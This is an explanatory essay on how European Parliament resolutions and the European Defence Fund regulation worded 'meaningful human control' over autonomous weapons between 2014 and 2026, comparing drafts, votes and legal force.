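# Meaningful human control in European Parliament texts on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

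## What does meaningful human control mean, and what force does a European Parliament text have?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN and EU documents often call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), but define the term differently. The European Parliament, the elected chamber that makes European Union law together with the Council of national ministers, has adopted texts on them since 2014. States discuss them in Geneva in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also proposed its own rules. Much of the debate is about the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed legal definition. How much Parliament demands in a text therefore depends on the wording around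 the phrase, and what the text can achieve depends on its type.

### After activation

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons come to strike a target. After a person switches the system on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or sound. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and applies force when they match. The user sets the conditions for a strike but does not choose the specific strike, and cannot know in advance who or what will meet those conditions, or exactly when and where.

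A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapon systems, along with some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend against incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target already defined, and software that only helps people decide.

The "critical functions" are selecting a target and attacking it. The term was in use at an expert meeting the ICRC held in 2014. According to the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers using force against it, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. That breadth leaves room for evasion, since "control over target selection" could mean control over every step from search to choice or only over the last step.

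The human's role is usually described as being in, on or out of the "loop", and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets while supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, and according to the ICRC, almost all such systems in use today are supervised by a human operator. A rule requiring human approval for every attack would therefore exclude these weapons, while a rule requiring human supervision would allow most of those already in use.

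The labels also don't show how much the human can do. Human Rights Watch cites the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, whose operator has about half a second to veto the machine's decision. Few people overrule a computer under such pressure, a tendency known as automation bias. Human Rights Watch therefore treats a weapon with very limited human supervision as effectively out of the loop and counts it among "fully autonomous weapons". The label can also depend on which mode a weapon is in. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot needed a human command to fire, but reportedly also had an automatic mode.

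### Why "meaningful"?

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". The group shares its name with the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. An early statement of the idea is the group's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. Lord Astor of Hever, a government spokesman in the House of Lords, had just promised that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet Ministry of Defence doctrine from 2011 described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as only a "small technical step". According to the doctrine, this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

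The two statements could coexist because "human control" by itself excludes almost nothing. Article 36 pointed out that a human sets some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and named three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Later that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group asked diplomats at what point human control stops being meaningful.

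Article 36 (2016) reduced the reasoning to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. "Meaningful" sets a minimum level of control that such a person does not have. Critics called the word vague. Article 36 largely agreed, but replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states said what control consists of. Its own account of control also included time and space, because in equally complex surroundings a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and so less under control.

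Control over individual attacks matters legally because international humanitarian law requires people to judge each attack: whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether to call the attack off. If a weapon can search for targets over a wide area for days, a commander might describe everything it does as one attack and make only one judgement, at the start. Requiring control over individual attacks would prevent this. Judgement here means a person's own assessment of whether a use of force is lawful and right, while control is the power to act on that assessment. An operator who presses a button without making the assessment has the power to act but exercises no judgement, and a commander who sees that a strike would be unlawful but cannot recall the weapon lacks control.

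The British government rejected the conclusion in 2013, when Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told the House of Commons that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate these weapons. Some lawyers still argue that the test should be whether a weapon's attacks comply with the law, regardless of how much a human does. The organisation Article 36 answers that the law addresses only people. In its view, a machine that fires at certain heat patterns is not applying legal rules, so a human must have judged beforehand that the process would be lawful.

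As the phrase spread, speakers often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that control might now be over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. The difference matters because a government that keeps an off switch can say that it controls the weapon system, even if nobody looks at any of the targets.

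### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered the best-known philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the weapon as part of this mechanism and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

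Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must do so reliably, so that if the facts were different, its behaviour would change in the right way. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results but relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon would fail in the same way if it recognised fighters by a feature that only happened to appear with them in its training data, and tests on similar data would not reveal the fault.

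Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use can understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one intended any harm.

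On this account, a human need not be present at the moment of attack. Some campaigners, including the roboethicist Peter Asaro, disagree and insist that a human make a decision close in time to each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that proper NATO targeting procedures before launch can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders today understand the technology well enough for procedures alone to ensure control. In their view, a robot that started attacks unsupervised on a battlefield today would not be under meaningful human control.

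They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and is culpable because of that control. Meaningful human control and compliance with international humanitarian law are therefore separate demands, and a text that contains one does not necessarily contain the other.

Later writers have kept the two conditions but disagree about how to apply them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, takes their purpose to be avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on system design, found that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs in order to satisfy them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) still relies on both conditions, and adds that a system can track people's immediate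 reasons perfectly but fail to track their more distant ones. The account is more useful to legislators for testing wording than as wording to copy, because it leaves open the political choice of whose reasons count.

### The legal force of a Parliament text

Most of what the Parliament has said about autonomous weapon systems is in resolutions. A resolution records the position of a majority in plenary (the full assembly) and does not bind governments, armies or companies. Its force is political, in that members can hold ministers to it in debate and build on its wording in later texts.

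Political groups can table a motion for a resolution at the end of a debate, without a committee report. A committee can also propose a resolution in an own-initiative report, on a subject that no one has referred to it. Under Rule 55 of the European Parliament's Rules of Procedure (2025), it first needs permission from the Conference of Presidents (the Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups). In the standard procedure, only the rapporteur (the member who drafts the report) or at least a tenth of all members can table amendments in plenary, though groups may offer alternative motions. Rule 55 lifts these limits on amendments for strategic reports and certain annual ones. The plenary votes on the motion for a resolution and not on the rapporteur's explanatory statement, so the statement is not evidence of what the Parliament decided.

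The European Parliament can also address recommendations on the Union's external policies to the Council or the EU's foreign policy chief. Either may disregard them. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can ask the European Commission to propose a law if a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those voting, agree. The Commission may decline if it gives reasons, even when the request comes with a complete draft regulation.

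Only legislation is legally binding. In the ordinary procedure, the Commission proposes a text, which becomes law when the Parliament and the Council adopt it in identical form. Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund to pay for joint defence research and development, is such a law. The Parliament's opening position in the negotiations is not law, and negotiators can drop its wording before they reach a deal.

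The Parliament cannot use this procedure to tell national armies which weapons to use. Member states command the forces and buy most of the equipment. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each of them and rules out legislative acts in foreign and security policy, which includes defence. Under Article 42(2), a common defence requires a unanimous decision by the heads of state or government. However, the Union can legislate on industry and research, and it can use those powers to refuse funding for weapons it cannot ban.

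This division also explains which committees draft the texts. The Foreign Affairs Committee long led on defence, with security and defence (SEDE) as its subcommittee. The European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024) made SEDE a full committee of 43 members, whose remit includes defence research, arms control and disarmament. According to Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025), members were still disputing its exact responsibilities when it first met in January 2025. The Legal Affairs Committee has drafted reports on artificial intelligence and international law. The industry committee is involved in funding laws and is listed with SEDE on the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026), a notice about a draft law.

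### Five questions for reading the texts

The same phrase can express a strict demand or a loose one, so a reader comparing two texts has to examine the wording of each in detail. The reader can find most of the differences by asking five questions.

1. What must the human do? The answer may be to approve each attack, to supervise and be able to stop it, to exercise judgement, or only to set limits in advance.
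2. Over which function? A text may require control over the weapon system as a whole, over selecting targets, over attacking them, or over each individual attack.
3. At what moment? The ICRC distinguishes development, activation and operation, and asks whether control in the first two stages can make up for little or none in the last.
4. Under what rule? The wording may amount to a ban, to a condition on use or funding, or to advice. The type of document matters as well, since a ban in a resolution is a call for a ban.
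5. Who is accountable? Candidates include the operator, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the state. The ICRC warns that programmers and commanders may lack the knowledge or intent that a war crimes conviction requires, although the state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces.

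## How did the Parliament's wording change between 2014 and 2021?

The European Parliament took a position on autonomous weapon systems in February 2014, twice in 2018 and again in January 2021. Its requirements for human control grew stricter between 2014 and September 2018, though not at every step. The 2021 resolution has the most detailed wording on judgement and responsibility, but it also sets out conditions under which the weapons Parliament wanted to ban would be lawful.

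### "Without human intervention"

The 2014 resolution was mainly about remotely piloted drones and targeted killings outside war zones. Five political groups tabled it, and members passed it on 27 February by 534 votes to 49. The only clause on autonomous weapons in the European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) is in a list of demands to the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and the Council. It calls on them to "ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons" that enable strikes "without human intervention". The clause passed unchanged, as a quotation in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) confirms.

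Members did not define "intervention", and nothing else in the resolution indicates which meaning applies. If launching the weapon counts, the ban covers almost no weapons, because a person switches on every weapon. If only approving a strike counts, the ban covers close-in guns that shoot down missiles while an operator watches. If a chance to stop the strike is enough, the ban allows those guns.

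Read literally, the verb "enable" extends the ban to any weapon that can strike without human intervention, however an army uses it. This would include a sentry gun with an automatic mode, which the SGR-1 reportedly had, even when its owner selects a different mode.

Members made demands about accountability only for drones. They asked states to investigate reported civilian deaths, publicly identify those responsible, punish them and compensate the victims' families. A drone has a pilot who can be held responsible. Members did not ask who would be responsible for a strike by a weapon without a pilot.

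### From intervention to control

On 5 July 2018 the Parliament adopted a recommendation to the Council on the coming session of the UN General Assembly. The Parliament now wanted states to negotiate a worldwide ban on weapons that "lack human control over the use of force". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* gives the vote as 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions, and credits the Greens/EFA group with the recommendation on armed robots.

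The new wording is stricter in two ways. "Control" suggests a lasting power, whereas "intervention" can be a single act, and tying control to "the use of force" makes it harder to argue that pressing the launch button is enough. But members did not write "meaningful", and the British government had used "human control" without that qualifier in 2013 while keeping almost every option open. The Parliament also now asked European governments to negotiate a ban with the rest of the world, starting from a common EU position, whereas in 2014 it had asked them to impose one. The 390 votes are a poor measure of support for this request, since members were voting on a whole list of UN business.

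### What the groups negotiated in September 2018

Two months later the Parliament adopted its first resolution devoted to autonomous weapon systems. The Greens had initiated it, and according to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), they wanted a common EU position, an international ban treaty and no European Defence Fund money for such weapons. Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, lists seven separate motions and a joint motion that replaced most of them. Six groups tabled the joint motion, including the largest, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). In the debate on 11 September, Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told members that the subject might look like science fiction but was not (Psaledakis, 2018). Members passed the resolution the next day by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

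The Greens' and the EPP's motions differ most. In the European Parliament's *Ontwerpresolutie over autonome wapensystemen* (2018), published in Dutch, the Greens feared an arms race. In the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the EPP feared that Europe would lose its technological edge if it adopted "too many self-imposed restrictions" and other powers did not adopt similar ones.

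| | Greens' motion | EPP's motion | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons concerned | Those that select and attack targets without significant human intervention | Those designed to modify their own logic, disregard their tasking and change their rules of engagement | Those without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
| Ban | International ban; research to be prevented too | None | Binding treaty prohibiting LAWS |
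| Control | Over critical functions, during deployment | Enough to change the tasking or end an engagement | Over critical functions, "including during deployment" |
| Accountability | Not mentioned | Humans remain accountable for decisions over life and death | Humans remain responsible for decisions over life and death |
| Weapons in service | Not mentioned | None held by EU forces or their allies is a LAWS | None held by EU forces is a LAWS |

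The Greens prevailed on the main points. The EPP's motion called for neither a ban nor a treaty, yet the group signed a text demanding "a legally binding instrument prohibiting" these weapons. The EPP motion's definition of autonomy covered only weapons designed to disregard orders. Few armies would buy such weapons, so a ban based on that definition would have had little effect. The adopted text instead defines LAWS as weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets".

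Neither motion has the word "individual" at that point, whereas the campaign group Article 36 had originally asked for control "over individual attacks". An attack can include many targets, so requiring control over each target is, if anything, stricter than requiring it over each attack. A commander who approves a search area and a target profile does not have control over each target.

The 2014 text left open when humans must exercise control. The later passage on the common EU position settles this with the phrase "including during deployment", quoted in Conn (2018), *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*. Member states were divided over the timing. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Netherlands held that good programming before deployment was sufficient control.

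Members also reworded their earlier demand for a ban. In 2014 it covered weapons enabling strikes "without human intervention". In 2018, as quoted in *European Parliament’s New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*, it covered LAWS "enabling strikes to be carried out without meaningful human control". The new wording is an improvement, but it is redundant because LAWS already lack such control under the new definition. A reader could infer that some LAWS do have it and fall outside the ban, though in 2018 this was only loose drafting.

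The EPP's motion also excluded automated, remotely operated and teleoperated systems from the category of LAWS, along with weapons that defend forces or populations against incoming missiles, munitions and aircraft. It called for a human decision only before engaging an aircraft with people on board. The Parliament's summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, does not mention these exclusions, so it does not show whether members adopted or dropped them. It does record the statement that no weapon "currently operated by EU forces" is a LAWS, which has much the same effect. One could well doubt that a half-second veto like that of the C-RAM's operator is meaningful control, but under this statement guns already in European service in 2018 were not LAWS regardless.

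The EPP's motion mentions accountability, but the Greens' does not. The adopted resolution treats human involvement and oversight as central to lethal decisions, and The Brussels Times' *European Parliament speaks out against "killer robots"* reported that members called decisions over life and death a human responsibility. That principle does not yet specify who is responsible, because "humans" could mean the operator, the commander or the minister who bought the weapon.

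Campaigners were pleased with the new text, which PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, found more specific than that of 2014. CHAI, a Californian centre for AI safety, noted on its website in *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that members had cited the open letters of AI scientists and company founders. The Greens' motion also cites those letters, but the EPP's does not.

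### Judgement, and the power to switch off

Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, drafted the fourth text for the Legal Affairs Committee as an own-initiative report on AI and international law. It covers courts, hospitals and transport as well as war. The committee approved it in December 2020 by 16 votes to 4, and the plenary on 20 January 2021 by 364 to 274 with 52 abstentions.

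The Parliament's general rule for AI, military and civil, is that a human must always have "the means to correct, halt or disable it", according to the English wording quoted in *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Members listed the occasions for doing so: unforeseen behaviour, accidental intervention, cyberattacks, and interference or acquisition by outsiders. These are all faults or intrusions, so the list does not clearly cover a weapon that works as designed but is about to make an unlawful attack. The rule resembles the definition the EPP proposed in 2018, under which control is meaningful if an operator can change the tasking or end an engagement.

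The adjective varies between language versions. The English text requires "meaningful human control" here, while the committee's French text, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), has "véritable contrôle humain" (genuine human control). The Bulgarian version of the adopted resolution, the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021), refers to human control without an adjective.

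Members went considerably further on weapons. Under paragraph 27 of the adopted text, only human operators may decide to select a target and take lethal action, and they must exercise control, oversight and the necessary judgement, in line with proportionality and necessity. The better-known phrase "meaningful control and judgement" comes from the European Parliament's press release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. Janes, a defence publisher, then quoted the phrase as the report's own. The release left out oversight and applied the rule to "an autonomous weapon system", whereas the adopted text covers any weapon system with a degree of autonomy. The adopted text is therefore broader and, taken literally, requires a human in the loop for every target.

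Other paragraphs explain what judgement involves. A human must always assess proportionality, that is, whether the harm an attack would do is acceptable in relation to its aim. The operator must fully understand the situation, notice when circumstances change and be able to intervene in an attack or stop it. Members also warned against human decisions that rest only on data, profiles and recommendations from machines. No earlier Parliament text had addressed this problem, which is similar to Article 36's complaint about a person pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it.

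The origin of the word "judgement" is harder to establish. The Parliament adopted its resolution on the ethics of AI first, in October 2020, but this does not show that the ethics resolution introduced the word, because the January resolution was in preparation at the same time. The European Parliament's file on the Lebreton report dates the committee draft to July 2020 and the members' amendments to September. The January resolution also opens with a list of earlier texts that includes the September 2018 resolution but not the one on ethics. The word was already in use outside the Parliament. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) reproduces a list of terms from the GGE's 2018 report that includes judgement alongside control, supervision and involvement.

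The Parliament's wording on accountability clearly became stricter. The Parliament stated that autonomous decision-making "should not absolve humans from responsibility" and that it must be possible to identify the person responsible for a decision. It held member states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for the effects of AI systems, including accidental and unwanted ones. Members did not divide that responsibility between operator and commander, and did not mention manufacturers in this passage.

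### Banned and lawful in the same resolution

Paragraph 27 also repeats the 2018 definition of LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control over critical functions, and recalls the Parliament's call to prohibit them. In paragraph 29, members insisted on a ban on "killer robots". But in paragraph 34 they wrote that LAWS should be used only as a last resort and are lawful only under strict human control, with a human able to take command at any time. The plenary kept the last-resort condition from the committee's December version.

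Under the definition in paragraph 27, paragraph 34 makes weapons without meaningful human control lawful if they are under strict human control. If no weapon can meet this condition, paragraph 34 permits nothing, but then the last-resort condition and several later paragraphs would be pointless, because they would regulate weapons that were already banned. In those later paragraphs, members asked states to authorise LAWS only in specific cases, under procedures open to the public or at least to the national parliament. They also proposed adding LAWS to the weapons covered by the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales, and asked for a ban on making LAWS look human.

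The more natural reading is that "LAWS" changes meaning between the two paragraphs. In paragraph 34 it must refer to any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, whether or not a human supervises it. On this reading, the Parliament allowed such weapons as a last resort if a human on the loop could take over, and wanted to ban without exception only those with the human "off the loop". Kakko defends a similar position, arguing that LAWS and meaningful human control are compatible and that such control might even enable the use of LAWS. Allowing supervised weapons is a retreat from the September 2018 definition, if that definition is taken literally. It also conflicts with the rest of paragraph 27, since a supervisor who can take over has not necessarily decided to select each target.

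The "last resort" condition adds less protection than it seems to, because members did not say what an army must try first or who decides that nothing else is left. A losing army might consider the condition met every day. Kakko noted that the last-resort argument had recently entered regulatory texts on AI and deserved attention because of the uses it might allow without any human control. Paragraph 34 rules out weapons with no human oversight but does not say how much oversight is enough.

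*Artificial intelligence*, B2's defence news item on the vote, called the position firm but "still considered too weak for some". Such criticism was probably aimed mainly at paragraph 34. Lebreton argued that the challenges of AI needed "legal responses". Janes quoted him as saying that AI must remain a tool "used only to assist decision-making or help when taking action", which operators can correct or disable. According to another Janes report, he had also said at the committee stage that the decision process must be traceable so that the person who decided can be held responsible. His sentence and the resolution both contain two ideas: that AI may only assist decisions, which rules out a weapon that chooses its own targets, and that AI may also help with action while a human can switch it off, which allows a supervised weapon.

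### Why only 364 votes?

The majority fell from 82% of the votes cast in September 2018 to 53% in January 2021, but the fall could have had causes other than weaker support for human control. In 2018 members voted on little besides autonomous weapons, and six groups had agreed the wording beforehand. The 2021 report also dealt with a possible moratorium on facial recognition, a ban on social scoring, AI in the courts and patients' data, so a member could accept everything it said about weapons and still object to the rest. A member who wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons could also have voted against paragraph 34. The Parliament's membership had changed too, after an election and the departure of the British members.

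The rapporteur's party may also have affected the vote. Lebreton announced the result as the adoption of "the RN report", referring to Rassemblement National, the French far-right party. Members who refuse on principle to support that party's texts had a reason to vote against this one that was unrelated to weapons. The totals do not show how many of the 274 members who voted against did so for that reason.

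## What happened to the wording in EU law and in the texts adopted since 2022?

On 29 April 2021, three months after the vote on the Lebreton report, the Parliament and the Council made meaningful human control a condition for funding in binding law, though in much looser words than those of the September 2018 resolution. In 2026, the Parliament asked in a resolution on drones for a human in the loop to ensure control over lethal force, but it did not mention human control over weapons in that year's resolution on defence policy or in its recommendation on the United Nations.

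### What the European Defence Fund may not pay for

The condition is in the European Defence Fund regulation. In *The European Defence Fund*, Turek (2024) called the regulation the first legally binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek is a data protection lawyer at the Parliament but was giving a personal opinion, in a report that the director of Article 36 edited.

The wording appears in recital 10 of the preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, and Article 10 makes it a rule. The Fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack them in "strikes against humans". It may still support early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

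The word "possibility" weakens the rule most, because a weapon qualifies for funding if a human can control it, even if no one does. The SGR-1 sentry gun would therefore qualify even if the buyer meant to run it in automatic mode. The ban that the Parliament called for in 2014, read literally, would have covered the gun.

The looser wording is partly defensible because the Fund pays for designs years before any army uses them, so its officials can check only what a design allows. But the legislators could have refused money to any design that allows uncontrolled strikes. The word "meaningful" still excludes some weapons, arguably any that allow only a veto as brief as the C-RAM's. However, the regulation does not define the term, so an official who wants to approve such a weapon can interpret it differently.

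The limit to "strikes against humans" is nearly as important. A weapon that attacks radar stations by itself does not carry out strikes against humans in any ordinary sense. A weapon that attacks tanks kills the crews, but its developer could say that the target is the vehicle. The September 2018 resolution made no such distinction, because it defined LAWS by the lack of control over "individual targets" of any kind. The regulation also omits the word "individual", so one human decision covering a whole group of targets might satisfy it.

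The exception for defensive systems is easier to justify because it mainly concerns stopping incoming missiles and drones, when there is often no time for a human decision. The EPP had wanted something similar in 2018. Armies describe much of what they buy as defensive, but "countermeasures" suggests a response to an incoming weapon, so the exception should not cover a gun that fires at people who cross a border.

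It is less clear how early in a project the exclusion applies. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)476* (2021), the regulation has separate titles for research and for development, preceded by provisions common to both. Article 10 is one of the common provisions, so the exclusion should cover research too. But a company could argue that target-recognition software is a component with many uses, and that a project to write it does not develop a weapon.

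Recital 10 also rules out support for products that international law prohibits, and makes the eligibility of new products depend on how that law develops. If a treaty like the one the Parliament has called for prohibited certain autonomous weapon systems, the Fund would have to stop spending EU budget money on them, even if nobody amended the regulation.

Enforcement depends largely on what applicants disclose. ENAAT (2025), a European network of campaigners against the arms trade, found that the legal and ethical checks rest mainly on self-assessments by the applicants, mostly companies, and called these a box-ticking exercise. It also noted that the Commission excluded no company from the Fund's 2021 call under the EU's general financial rules, but this proves little about autonomous weapons because those rules concern companies' conduct, not what a weapon can do. Self-assessment is the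 more serious problem, because a company has an interest in finding that meaningful control of its own product is possible, and the wording makes it easy to reach that conclusion.

### A new fund, and an AI law without weapons

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the Defence Fund regulation and move defence research into a larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. The exclusion would then end unless the new law restated it.

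The European Parliament asked in paragraph 52 of its resolution of 21 January, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026), that the new fund "retain all the criteria and modalities" of the existing defence industry programmes, particularly the criteria of the European Defence Fund. Read literally, this includes the exclusion, which is an eligibility criterion. But members did not name the exclusion, and the rest of the paragraph is about larger budgets and faster procurement. A negotiator who kept only the rules on which companies may apply could claim to have followed most of the paragraph.

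One day later, in the resolution on drones, members wrote that funding for drones and anti-drone systems should depend "exclusively on criteria of efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance". These criteria do not include human control. The sentence is in paragraph 134, under a heading that mentions "ESG conditionality" (environmental, social and governance requirements), so members probably wanted to remove those requirements. Taken literally, though, "exclusively" would also remove the exclusion, contradicting what Parliament had asked for the day before.

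The Council of the EU settled most of its negotiating position on 16 June 2026, in *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). What happens to the exclusion depends on the text that the Council and the Parliament finally agree on. In the negotiations, the Parliament could go beyond defending the old wording and ask for actual control instead of the possibility of control, or for a rule that also covers strikes on vehicles and buildings.

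The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that humans be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU law therefore imposes no such requirement on an army that uses an autonomous weapon system. According to the preamble, the Act exempts military systems because defence is a matter for the member states and international law is the better framework for AI and lethal force. If a system is sold for both civilian and military use, the Act applies to its civilian use.

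### Two texts without a clause on human control

The references at the top of the annual resolutions on security and defence policy are one sign of how attention shifted. The European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the Common Security and Defence Policy* (2021), which contains Nathalie Loiseau's draft of the February 2022 resolution, still cited both the 2014 resolution on armed drones and the 2018 resolution on autonomous weapon systems. The plenary voted a week before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The January 2026 resolution has a long list of references, but it includes neither text.

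Parliament passed the January 2026 resolution by 395 votes to 197, with 70 abstentions. None of its 88 paragraphs deals with human control over weapons, human judgement in attacks or responsibility for what an autonomous weapon system does. Paragraph 30, on arms control, covers weapons of mass destruction and arms exports. Paragraph 33 lists drones and artificial intelligence among the capabilities that Europe must develop, and in paragraph 46 Parliament urges Europe's armed forces to learn from Ukraine's "unmanned and autonomous systems". Elsewhere in the resolution, "autonomy" usually refers to Europe's ability to act without the United States.

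SEDE may have omitted the subject because it could leave it to its report on drones, which was also before the plenary that week. This does not explain the same omission from the recommendation on the UN General Assembly, which the Foreign Affairs Committee prepared and members adopted on 20 May 2026 by 369 votes to 160, with 112 abstentions. In July 2018 the Parliament had used the same kind of recommendation to call for a worldwide ban on weapons without human control.

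The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the 81st session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2026) contains no such request. Its point on disarmament names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On disinformation, members express concern about AI language models without adequate safeguards. They reaffirm the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN declaration with a passage on autonomous weapons, but only in general terms. They also ask governments to "safeguard and reinforce" arms control frameworks, which could include the talks in Geneva.

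The Parliament's earlier position still stands, since a resolution does not lapse because a later one does not mention the subject. But the omission makes the position less useful. A minister reading the Parliament's priorities for the UN in 2026 would not find autonomous weapons among them, although governments were discussing rules for these weapons that year.

### One paragraph on human control in the drones resolution

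The European Parliament adopted *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) on 22 January 2026, after Russian drones had entered the airspace of several member states. Most of the resolution is about production, supply chains, training and money. Only one of its 327 paragraphs contains a rule on human control over weapons. In that paragraph, number 180, members call on states to ensure that international law strictly governs the development and deployment of new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities. They add a "human-in-the-loop principle to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force".

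Paragraph 180 is stricter than paragraph 34 of the 2021 resolution, which allowed a human on the loop (supervising the system) as a last resort. Under paragraph 180, supervision would no longer be enough for lethal force.

In other respects the paragraph requires less than the earlier texts. It requires control over lethal force but does not mention target selection, so a drone could select targets and need human approval only to fire. It also does not mention judgement, which the 2021 resolution required in detail. It leaves member states to decide what the principle means. The title of the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) describes their approaches to meaningful human control.

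Members asked for neither a ban on autonomous weapon systems nor a treaty. The closest they came was paragraph 91, which calls for binding EU rules on military drone operations, including rules of engagement and "ethical safeguards". These rules are meant to make joint operations easier. According to the European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), the official summary of the vote, the resolution passed by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. The summary does not mention human control.

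Several other paragraphs call for more autonomy. The phrase that sounds most alarming, "autonomous decision cycles" in paragraph 57, is probably harmless. The paragraph recommends drone strike teams with such cycles, which most likely means that soldiers can act without waiting for a distant headquarters, rather than that machines decide. The paragraph before it praises Ukraine's decentralised drone units, which platoons control, and the one after it is about forming company-level units. Teams that act this independently can still have a human in the loop, although that human is junior and has little time.

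In paragraph 177, members cite Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries, as a reason to promote AI in the European drone industry. They say the operation's technology enabled drones "to autonomously identify and engage military targets", which are the critical functions. They also encourage the European Defence Fund to support AI for the "autonomous operation and navigation" of drones. Navigation alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon system in the ICRC's sense, but "operation" could include attacking.

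The example also shows how much the Fund's exclusion still allows. Spiderweb mainly targeted parked aircraft. Developers of drones that find and destroy such aircraft by themselves could apply for EU money by arguing that their project involves no strikes against humans.

Members also ask for the Fund to finance research on "AI autonomy" (paragraph 120) and for "swarm autonomy" in the European defence industry (paragraph 81). In paragraph 248, they say that drone operators need places to train in "autonomous targeting".

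In paragraph 179 members warned of fully autonomous swarms, deep strikes and targeted assassinations. But they wrote of what will happen "once" fully autonomous drones are on the battlefield, as if their arrival were certain, and described the result as a problem for military and civil emergency planners. In 2014 the Parliament had objected to targeted killings by states that used drones, while in 2026 members were thinking mainly of attacks on Europe.

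### Contradiction or firm limit?

One reading is that the resolution contradicts itself, because members wanted drones that find and attack targets on their own but also wanted a human to approve every use of lethal force. Paragraphs 27 and 51 are identical, as are paragraphs 61 and 94, so nobody seems to have edited the whole text very closely, and a contradiction could also have been missed.

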